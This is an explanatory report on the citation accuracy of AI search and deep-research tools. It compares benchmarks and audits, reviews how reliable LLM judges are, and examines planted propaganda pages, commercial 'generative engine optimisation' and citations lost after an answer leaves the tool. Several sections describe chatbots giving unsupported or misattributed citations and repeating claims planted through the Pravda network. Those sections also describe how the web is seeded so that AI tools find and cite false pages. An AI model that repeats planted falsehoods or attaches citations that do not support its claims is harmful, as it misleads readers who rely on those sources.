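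A narrower test in biomedicine found a lower error rate. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave AI agents unanswered medical questions and let them search ten biomedical databases. Jeong checked 4,863 citations from three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and found that 0.7% had an identifier that matched no record. The first check gave a figure more than ten times higher because the checking program counted temporary refusals by the database as missing records.

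Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% led to one that did not support the claim. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a Covid vaccine's effectiveness and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to a study of eye disease. Jeong suggests that this kind of error may be more dangerous than an invented reference, though nobody has tested this.

The average combines very different rates: 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, which supplied most of the citations; 20.2% for Qwen3.6; and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, which supplied only 97. Jeong also tested Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but only on how well they answered, so the citation figures don't cover them. The figures also don't generalize to other subjects. Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing, *ResearchMath*, in which about 54% of references were fabricated.

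The 15.9% covers only cited papers that gave the claim no support. Jeong's table lists another 46.7% of citations as giving partial support, which leaves 37.4% with full support, although the paper elsewhere gives the partial figure as 28.1%. On the table's figures, 84% of citations are acceptable if partial support counts, and 37% if only full support does.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether extra searching improves citations. They limited two models' tool calls (requests to search the web or open a page) and raised the limit from 2 to 150. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claim.

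| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The reported average drop of 42% is in percentage points. The rate fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, which are relative drops of about four fifths and a little over a quarter. The shares of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% at every limit.

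Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. A model that has processed a hundred pages may cite one page for a fact that came from another. This explanation is plausible and fits the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to the stages where a system combines many documents.

The scoring rules could also explain part of the decline. A model that has searched more can combine several sources in one sentence, and the judge then marks down each source for lacking what the others supply. Longer reports may also have more sentences sharing one citation. Separating these explanations would require a judge that reads all of a sentence's sources together.

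Another problem is that the paper does not report sample sizes for this test. The percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls could come from as few as 39 citations. GPT-5.4's results barely change between 30 and 100 calls, and most of its decline occurs in the first and last steps. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing for these two models, but its size is not.

### Audits of products as people use them

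In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues collected answers from the public websites of AI search and research products in August 2025. They asked 303 questions. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 of them. The other 168 were about public controversies and leaned towards one side, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

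They summarise citation accuracy as 40–80%, but their detailed results go lower:

| Product | Citations that supported their claim | One-sided answers on debated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com ARI | 39.3% | 0.0% |
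| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 69.7% |

The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini instead of 50.3%. Perplexity's results are also hard to reconcile. More than half of its citations supported their claims, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

GPT-5 did much better in deep research mode than with ordinary search, even though deep research used more sources. This complicates the finding that more searching makes citations worse. But the two modes differ in more than the number of searches, and OpenAI may have trained deep research to cite more carefully.

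An answer counted as one-sided if it included no statements for the position or none against it. By this measure, most products usually gave one-sided answers that matched the slant of the question. GPT-5 deep research did so in more than half of its answers, even though its citations were the most accurate of the group. Checking its links would confirm much of what it wrote but would not reveal the arguments it left out.

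Perplexity's own benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), scores reports on 100 tasks against lists of criteria that experts helped write. About five of the 39 criteria for a typical task concern citations. On these, Perplexity's research product scored highest at 64.6%, followed by Gemini's at 51.5% and OpenAI's, using the o3 model, at 45.8%. The scores are weighted points for citing primary documents, so they do not measure the share of citations that support their claims. A report can lose points for omitting a document the experts wanted even if all its citations are accurate.

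Perplexity's product won the company's own test, which is a reason for suspicion, but two steps made the test harder for Perplexity in particular. The tasks came from requests that had gone badly for its users, and the experts had to revise any task on which its product scored above 90%.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants' answers about news. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had problems with sourcing. The article still used these figures in July 2026, so a successor study had probably not appeared by then. Columbia Journalism Review's earlier *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search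 engines and judged all of them bad at citing news.

The EBU and the BBC counted answers, and this makes errors look more common than a count of citations would. If an answer has five citations and each has an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%.

A sourcing problem in 31% of answers is therefore compatible with a fairly low error rate per citation, or with a much higher one if the bad citations cluster in a few answers.

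### Why the tests disagree

Du and colleagues' benchmark has the most favourable results. Citation accuracy was 90% for Perplexity's deep research, 84% for Grok's, 81% for Gemini's and 78% for OpenAI's. The lowest score in the full results for 16 systems from early 2025 was 39%, although people often quote the range as 78–94%. Two Perplexity models with ordinary search scored below 50%.

Even so, Perplexity's deep research scores only 58% in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, compared with 90% on this benchmark, and Gemini's scores 50%, compared with 81%. The products may have changed in the months between, and the questions were different. But how the results are counted also matters a great deal, as an invented example shows.

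Suppose a report makes 100 claims that need a source. Sixty of them have one citation each, and 10 of those links do not open. Of the 50 pages that can be read, 30 support their claim fully, 10 support part of it and 10 support none of it.

| What the researcher counts | Score |
|---|---|
| At least partial support, among readable pages | 40/50 = 80% |
| Full support, among readable pages | 30/50 = 60% |
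| Full support, among all citations | 30/60 = 50% |
| Full support, among all claims that need a source | 30/100 = 30% |

All four scores are correct descriptions of one report. The published tests differ in just these ways:

| Test | The score is a share of | Claims without a citation | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Distinct pairs of claim and cited page | Ignored | The text of the page |
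| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentence and cited page | Inherit the next citation in the passage | The text of the page, cut at 5,000 characters when judging relevance |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | Ignored | The full text, leaving out the 15% of pages that could not be opened |
| Jeong | Citations to papers that exist | Ignored | Title and abstract |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a source | Count as failures | The text the system itself retrieved |

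Uncited claims make the largest difference. AI-Q had a precision of 88% but a recall of 65% before Hirsch and colleagues tried their fixes. On a smaller set of 20 questions, recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit. But TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on general quality, so a reader could not have told from the polish of the text which system had better sources.

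Rao and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues' measure assumes that the cited pages can be retrieved. Both groups examined reports from Gemini's deep research. Du and colleagues found that 81.4% of the citations supported their claims, and Rao and colleagues later found that 18.5% of the addresses did not open. If Du and colleagues had counted those addresses as failures, nearly every page that did open would have had to support its claim, which would be remarkable for any system. It is more likely that many unreadable pages were left out of the calculation, though the two groups counted different units and some links may have stopped working between the studies.

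A judge that reads only part of a source can give a score that is too low. Five thousand characters is roughly 800 words, so a judge that stops there will miss a figure near the end of a long article. Onweller and colleagues state this limit for the judge of relevance but don't give one for the judge of facts. If it applied to both, some of the claims counted as unsupported were supported further down the page. Jeong tested a similar concern by giving a judge the full text of papers, instead of only the abstracts, for 149 citations. The share of wrong papers hardly changed, at 16.1%, so the shortened text did not explain the result in that case.

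Du and colleagues also merge statements that report the same fact from the same page, while Onweller and colleagues score every sentence. If a model repeats a fact five times, scoring every sentence counts it five times, which raises the model's score if the cited source supports the fact and lowers it otherwise.

### How reliable the judges are

LLM judges make these studies practical. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 comparisons between statements and sources, too many for people to make. But an LLM judge's verdicts often differ from those of people and of other LLM judges.

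Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had two annotators repeat 100 of those comparisons by hand and found a correlation of 0.62 with the judge, which they call moderate. Hirsch and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their human annotators reached 0.71 with one another and 0.62 with the judge, so part of the disagreement with the judge comes from the difficulty of the task. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50–100 of its decisions but did not publish an agreement rate. Du and colleagues compared their report-quality scores, but not their citation scores, with human ratings.

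Changing the judge can change a result substantially. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GLM-5.1 as the judge in Jeong's study, the share of wrong papers fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. The two models agreed fairly well on a sample (kappa 0.755). Agreement with people who were not medical experts was lower (0.29 and 0.51), and they flagged fewer citations as wrong. Jeong treats the rate as provisional until experts have reviewed it.

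*DRACO* reports a larger difference between judges. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the same system first, and the order of the others was mostly stable. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave notably high scores to other Claude models. It scored Claude Opus 4.5 twelve points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did, but scored Gemini's research product only two points higher. Judges may prefer answers that resemble their own, which could affect rankings as well as scores.

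A simple formula shows why rankings tend to survive when scores do not. Let *s* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a supported claim, and *b* the chance that it wrongly accepts an unsupported one. The measured share is

*m* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.10, a tool whose claims are all supported scores 85%. A tool with a true rate of 90% scores 77.5%, and one with a true rate of 50% scores 47.5%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. The values of *a* and *b* here are illustrative, because most of the studies do not publish them separately.

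Anyone who used such a judge to catch deceivers would face the same errors. Suppose it checks 1,000 citations, none meant to deceive, and 900 of them support their claims. If it flags 90 of the 100 bad citations and 135 of the good ones, 60% of its warnings are false. A person would still have to open the source before accusing anyone. If tools get one citation in ten wrong by accident, a writer whose citation does not support the text can plausibly blame the software.

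## Citations to real but unreliable or planted sources

Checking a claim only against the page it cites can pass a claim based on a false page as easily as one based on a true page. Someone who wants to mislead the public can therefore publish a false page and wait for an AI tool to find it and cite it accurately, without tampering with the tool.

### How a planted claim reaches an answer

A fabricated news report accused Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, of comparing Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". It imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and, as Euronews (2025) reported, used an AI imitation of Grosu's voice. The story spread through the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Meduza (2025), these sites only republish material from Russian state media and similar sources.

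Once search engines have indexed the copies, the forger has nothing more to do. When a user asks a chatbot whether Grosu made the remark, the chatbot searches the web, summarises one of the copies and links to it. Serious outlets seldom report on a remark that nobody made, so the search finds few other pages about it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the question to ten chatbots. Six repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites, where a reader would have found the same claim.

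This kind of publisher loses little when exposed. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Its *L* in the earlier inequality is already close to zero.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 of the foundation's claims. In 16.6% of responses, the model endorsed the material or treated it as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claim in some way. Some of the models were small or old, and OpenAI has since retired one, so current chatbots may do better.

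### Deliberate feeding or a lack of better sources

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, that the Pravda network deliberately targets AI systems. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the ten chatbots they tested repeated its false claims in 33% of answers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Researchers use the term *LLM grooming* for flooding the web with false claims so that language models absorb them in training or find them by searching.

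Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found little sign of LLM grooming in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 prompts, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the disinformation. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to back a false claim.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to *data voids*, topics that reliable outlets hardly cover. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 from prompts that the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda links. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of prompts and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that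 flagged it as disinformation.

Three prompts is a small sample, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. More importantly, the result can't settle whether anyone was deliberately feeding the chatbots. A lack of competing sources explains why a chatbot retrieves a planted page, but not why the page is there. A person who invents an event also creates a data void, because nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues concede that some voids may be artificial, and Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, considers the two sets of findings compatible.

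The newer tests differ mainly in their questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent falsehoods. For its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics with almost no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports by far the largest test, with nearly 90,000 responses from five models.

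| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, each asked in two ways | About a quarter failed to debunk the story clearly |
| GDI | Claims from pro-Kremlin sites on topics with little other coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |
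| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, even on the propaganda questions |

The 70% includes answers that repeated a claim without presenting it as true. When they repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral Large 48% of the time, or in roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. Those rates are still high, but they apply to questions few people ask. Greene and Shapiro's result is a better guide to ordinary questions about Ukraine, and it is reassuring. NPR also found that chatbots failed less often than traditional search results, though the AI summaries above those results failed more often.

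The evidence on intent now favours NewsGuard. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The files contain plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, meant to influence both people and chatbots. According to RBC-Ukraine, one German project involved about 200,000 web pages and a plan to train six AI platforms on them. But these are the agency's own proposals, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The files are therefore much stronger evidence of what the agency wanted to do than of whether it worked.

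### Many links, one origin

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated the claim, but added that every report it had found came from the Russian state outlets Sputnik and TASS, which were both citing a single source, the Russian Defence Ministry.

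In *circular citation*, sources seem to confirm one another but all rest on the same origin. It can arise by accident when websites copy a press release, but it can also be deliberate. In InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), Kateryna Sedova, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, says Russian operators try to overwhelm search engines with content that links to their own material.

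A small calculation shows how much a reader can lose by counting links. Suppose a site is three times as likely to carry a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and the odds that it is true start at 1 to 100. If five sites report it independently, the odds become

3⁵ : 100 = 243 : 100,

which is a probability of about 71%. If four of the sites copied the fifth, their reports add nothing. The odds are then 3 to 100, or about 3%. The answer shows five working, supporting links in both cases.

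AI systems may also mistake repetition for corroboration. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, analysed 160,860 citations from four Chinese AI platforms. For brands in the cited pages, the number of different sources mentioning a brand was the best predictor of whether it appeared in the answer. This is a correlation, and well-known brands get more mentions anyway. If repetition itself helps, though, copying an advertisement across several sites could make a brand more likely to appear.

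### Sources written by AI

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked how often AI search tools cite AI-generated text. They took 712 questions about politics, health and the environment from records of what people had asked AI tools, and put them to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and a program could extract the text of 19,154 of them. Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, classified 3,056 of these, or 16%, as AI-generated.

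Copilot had the highest rate at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). ChatGPT's percentage is a share of all the pages it cited, including those the program could not read, so its true rate is probably higher.

Detection errors probably make the measured share of AI-written pages too low. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This correction is rough because Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written.

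An AI-written page can be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on respectable sites, including the US government's archive of medical papers. The audit did not check whether the pages were accurate. The danger is that a fact invented by one model is published online, and another model then cites it as an outside source.

Reference works are an obvious route for unreliable or planted material. Wikipedia was the most cited site in the audit. Pangram flagged 28 cited pages from factually.co, which put it among the sites with the most AI-written pages. The site describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", and its homepage states that "Accuracy is hard". The Social Design Agency's imitation encyclopedias would exploit the same trust in reference works. At least three such sites about Armenia went online before their hosting company blocked them.

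### Paying to be cited

Companies want AI systems to cite them too. *Generative engine optimisation* is the business of getting a client's material into AI answers, as search engine optimisation gets it into search results. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 firms in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. Some firms write new pages for AI systems to find, and others edit material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, where a reader is less likely to recognise an advertisement.

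*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) suggests how much a brand might gain from being cited in AI answers. Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, and analysed 34,960 answers to questions that named no brand. When neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search process, GPT mentioned the brand 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the answer cited the brand's own website, the rates were 49.0% and 58.4%. A large gap remained when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same question.

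These figures don't prove that the citation caused the mention. A model might choose a brand first and then look up its website, much as models attach sources to answers they already have. But marketing departments will probably try to get cited anyway.

The Chinese platforms that Zhen and colleagues studied mostly cited third-party pages and rarely cited companies' official sites. A firm that wants to influence such answers therefore has a reason to place its message on someone else's page, for instance by writing a ranking of the "best" products and having it published there.

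Checking one AI tool for planted pages reveals little about the others. Tannenbaum's *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the citations of ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on 15 questions about marketing software. In 84.9% of comparisons between two tools answering the same question, the tools cited none of the same web addresses.

Miller warns that states could use these commercial techniques, and attributes the visibility of the Foundation to Battle Injustice to technical tricks of this kind. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Haversack of RAG*, objects that the Demos study showed only that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six. The objection is fair about the response rates, which show that models used the foundation's pages, but an ordinary data void could explain why the models found them.

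### Blocking, primary documents and tracing

The simplest remedy is a list of sites that a tool may not use. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 such sites. They appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but some answers still agreed with the false claim with the list in place.

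Blocking unreliable sites may have limited effect because the same claims are available elsewhere. The Decoder reported that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Filtering training data also cannot stop a model from finding the same stories through a live search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model with this kind of filtering, which removed Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions from its training texts.

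Ratings also work best for well-known sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, 59% of the cited websites appeared only once, and the 25 most cited sites accounted for 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Somebody would have to rate thousands of obscure sites, and a forger can open a new one at any time.

Preferring primary documents works well against impersonation. A fake video in the style of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When NPR asked about this, Meta AI cited *Le Point*. A search of the magazine's archive would have shown that it never published the story.

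The same rule fails when the original source is deliberately false. The primary document for the capture of Volnoye is the Russian Defence Ministry's statement, and for a product it is often the manufacturer's website. A primary document establishes who made a claim, but a reader still needs a reason to believe them.

Forethought proposes following citations back to their root, which deals directly with circular citation. Claude did a simple version of this for Volnoye when it traced the reports to the ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Tracing gets harder when a page names no source. Allaham and Diakopoulos searched 200 of the pages flagged as AI-written and found none that disclosed AI involvement. Software could still group pages with similar wording, but a model can reword a story in seconds.

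Another approach is to add reliable material on topics that have little of it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. Alyukov and colleagues suggest supporting journalism on neglected topics and warning users when a search finds few reliable sources. These measures do not require banning sites, but refuting a false story takes longer than inventing one.

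### Who decides which sources count

Any rating system gives somebody power over what AI tools treat as evidence. NPR identified state-aligned media by combining databases from a think tank, two companies, a researcher and the French government. In *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington calls for AI companies to give state-controlled media less weight. It notes that good newspapers often charge for access or block AI systems, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read.

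FDD concedes that no label for such media is perfect. It uses "state-aligned" for outlets that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence, and deciding which outlets qualify takes a lot of judgement. The label describes an outlet's loyalties rather than its accuracy. A state broadcaster may slant its coverage of its own government but report reliably on an earthquake, while a forged magazine video has no such value as a source.

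NewsGuard's business is rating news sites, and GDI recommends exclusion lists, so both benefit if chatbots appear to need such ratings or lists. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it makes the complaint about NewsGuard's unpublished prompts more serious. Google raised a different objection to NPR's test, calling the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use.

Zhen and colleagues quote a 2026 study by Alipour and colleagues, which found that AI search favours "already prominent voices" and risks "entrenching incumbents". A list of approved sources would probably strengthen this tendency. It would exclude many planted pages, but also local newspapers, small specialist sites and dissidents without an established publisher.

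Favouring official sources creates a related problem where the press is not free. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers in Chinese than in English about China's government and leaders. The researchers linked this to the government's control of Chinese-language media. A tool that ranked official Chinese sources highest would strengthen that influence.

GDI itself accepts that a tool may cite a hostile or sanctioned site if the answer identifies the source and puts the claim in context. Such labelling excludes no sources and lets readers judge for themselves, provided they see the label. Meta AI's warning that it could find no official confirmation of the story about Ukrainian soldiers did not appear until the sixth paragraph.

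## How citations are lost or removed after an answer leaves the tool

An accurate citation to a good source can still fail to reach the person who reads the claim. An app may hide the link, a second model may leave it out of a summary, or someone may copy the text without it. Much of this happens without bad intent, so it is hard to tell when someone has removed a source to deceive readers.

### From the tool to the reader

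Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who let Claude search the web, includes a sample answer about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The answer arrives in pieces. One piece, "Based on the search results," has no citation. The next gives the date and place, April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and has a separate record attached that contains the address and title of a Wikipedia article and a short quotation.

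If an app joins the pieces of text and ignores the record, its users will read that the answer is based on search results but won't see any. Even in the full record, Anthropic caps the quotation at 150 characters, and in this example it breaks off before any mention of Petoskey. Someone who sees only the quotation can confirm the date but has to open the article to confirm the place.

Even if the app shows the link, it can be lost when a user copies the sentence into a newsletter. Many programs keep links when formatted text is pasted, but a plain-text field drops them, and a screenshot keeps at most their appearance. If a subscriber then asks another model to summarise the newsletter, that model can use only the links that remain. It could search for a new source, but it might find a different page. When it merges several claims into one sentence, it also has to work out which link belongs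 to which claim.

Translating an answer can leave its web addresses intact, but a German reader who follows a link arrives at an English article. Software can no longer confirm a translated quotation by searching the source for its exact words. Software may also lose track of where each citation belongs. OpenAI's *Web search*, another guide for developers, explains that each citation has a start and an end position, counted in characters of the answer. If an editor cuts 50 characters from the first paragraph and nobody updates the positions, every later citation appears 50 characters too late in the text.

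People who republish a text often cite the place where they found it. The reader then gets a real link, but it leads to a copy, and the original evidence may be several copies further back.

Hirsch and colleagues measured a similar loss between the agents of deep research systems. Those systems are designed to produce cited reports, so an ordinary summariser would probably lose more. The experiment ended with the finished report, so it did not measure how often citations are lost in later copying or translation.

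Pasting an answer into a plain-text box can remove all its citations at once, and even modest losses add up over several rewritings. If each rewriting independently kept 80% of the citations (an invented figure), the share left after *n* rewritings would be 0.8ⁿ, or 51% after three and 33% after five.

### What providers require operators to show

An operator, the company or person who builds a product on a model, decides what its users see. Interfaces that return citations as separate data make omission easy, because the operator has to write extra code to display them. An honest operator may still prefer to leave them out, since links take up room on a phone and lead users away from the product. The three largest American providers each set a display rule for answers based on web search:

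| Provider | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Show inline citations as prominent, clickable links whenever they display web results or information from them |
| Anthropic | Include citations to the original source when they show Claude's output directly; if they modify it first, show citations "as appropriate" after consulting their lawyers |
| Google | Enable Google Search Suggestions |

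OpenAI's rule is the strictest of these because it covers information taken from web results as well as the results themselves. Anthropic's exception is wide, since it applies to any operator who reprocesses an answer or combines it with other material, as many products do. The current wording of Anthropic's *Web search tool* is also weaker than the version in place in September 2025, which told operators to make inline citations "clearly visible and clickable" when they displayed web results or information from them.

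Google makes the suggestions a condition of using its search with Gemini, but they don't identify the source of a particular claim as a citation does. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, from 2024, defined suggestions as links to a Google page, which help someone repeat a search. Those terms also let operators show a search-based answer only to the user who had asked for it, which would have ruled out republishing it. Google's current sample code for app developers includes a reminder to follow the company's rules on using and displaying such answers.

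These rules work mainly through contracts. Developers have to accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), for example, before they can build on Gemini. Providers can enforce some rules automatically, but hardly this one. When a developer continues a conversation that contains search results, Anthropic's software rejects the request unless the encrypted results come back unchanged. It cannot check the display in the same way, because the developer's own software draws the screen after the answer has left Anthropic's servers. To discover a breach, a provider would have to inspect the product or hear from someone who had.

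Operators can also discard the fuller record of a search. On request, OpenAI returns every address the model consulted, often more than the model cited, but its display rule covers only the citations. Anthropic lets developers drop search results from the response once Claude's code has processed them. Users may not notice that these records are missing, but an auditor would need them to check whether the model had retrieved the page it cited.

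### Downloadable models

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, or trained parameters, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model privately. A citation rule is often an instruction placed before the user's question, such as "give a source for every factual claim". The operator of a hosted service writes that instruction, but people who run the model themselves can leave it out. They also have no provider that can see their requests or close their account.

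Developers could train a model to cite by default, but further training can undo this, and deleting the citations from a finished answer is even easier. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide to building citation systems, includes a function of a few lines that strips citation markers from a text so that developers can tidy an answer before displaying it.

A hosted model offers only slightly more protection, because its users can also copy the text without the links. The provider can include citations by default, which helps against carelessness, and can monitor for abuse, but neither measure stops someone who has decided to publish without sources.

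### The corrected brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*

A text can also keep its citation but lose the feature that made a false claim easy to catch. This happened in a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, described the sequence of events in a letter to the lawyers, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the text with an AI tool and filing it without verifying the citations, and submitted a corrected brief. According to Will, the correction "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

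In Will's example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in another's interest, almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found no such principle in it.

The deleted quotation marks matter because software can easily check an exact quotation. Without them, the sentence becomes a paraphrase, and the error becomes a misattributed claim that somebody can find only by reading the case and judging whether it supports the sentence.

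The day after filing the correction, the plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". A database lookup could confirm that the authorities were real, but checking whether they supported the arguments required reading the cases. The defendants' lawyers had already read them, and they listed the remaining misdescriptions and pointed to similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' filings. They had the training to understand the cases and a client who stood to gain from the errors, which most readers of an online post lack.

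Will's letter left the penalty undecided. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Will later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not hold the law firm jointly responsible. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, accepted full responsibility.

A report of the penalty then left out an earlier public source. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, an entry in an online register of AI incidents, relies on a single article from the legal news service Law360 and quotes it for each fact, including the court's finding that the lawyer had shown a lack of care. The entry also states that nobody had reported what the errors were, but Will had described them in a public letter more than four months earlier. The register's publisher automatically checks entries against their sources, and a check against one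 news article could not have turned up the letter.

### Traces that survive by accident

Careless copying sometimes leaves a tool's internal citation labels in a published text. As OpenAI explains in its formatting guide, its models write each citation as a marker that contains the word "cite" and a label for the source, such as turn0search0. The number after "turn" identifies the use of the search tool that returned the source. The developer's software then replaces the marker with a link or deletes it. If that step fails, the label can remain in the copied text. Readers can't use it to find the source, because the list of results it refers to is only in the original conversation.

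Wikipedia's volunteer editors include such leftovers in their guide to signs of AI writing. They also list the tracking tags that ChatGPT and some other tools add to web addresses so that website owners can see where a visitor came from. A tag is good evidence that somebody got the link from an AI tool, but they may have written the surrounding text without its help.

In May 2025, a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several studies cited in the report did not exist. The Washington Post found "oaicite", a fragment of OpenAI's citation markup, in the web addresses of some references. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the report with a corrected version.

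The markup strongly suggested that someone had used an OpenAI tool to gather references, but it could not show which references were false, so reporters had to look up each one. Anyone who wants to hide AI use can delete these traces with search-and-replace, so the traces mostly expose careless people.

### Marks that identify AI text

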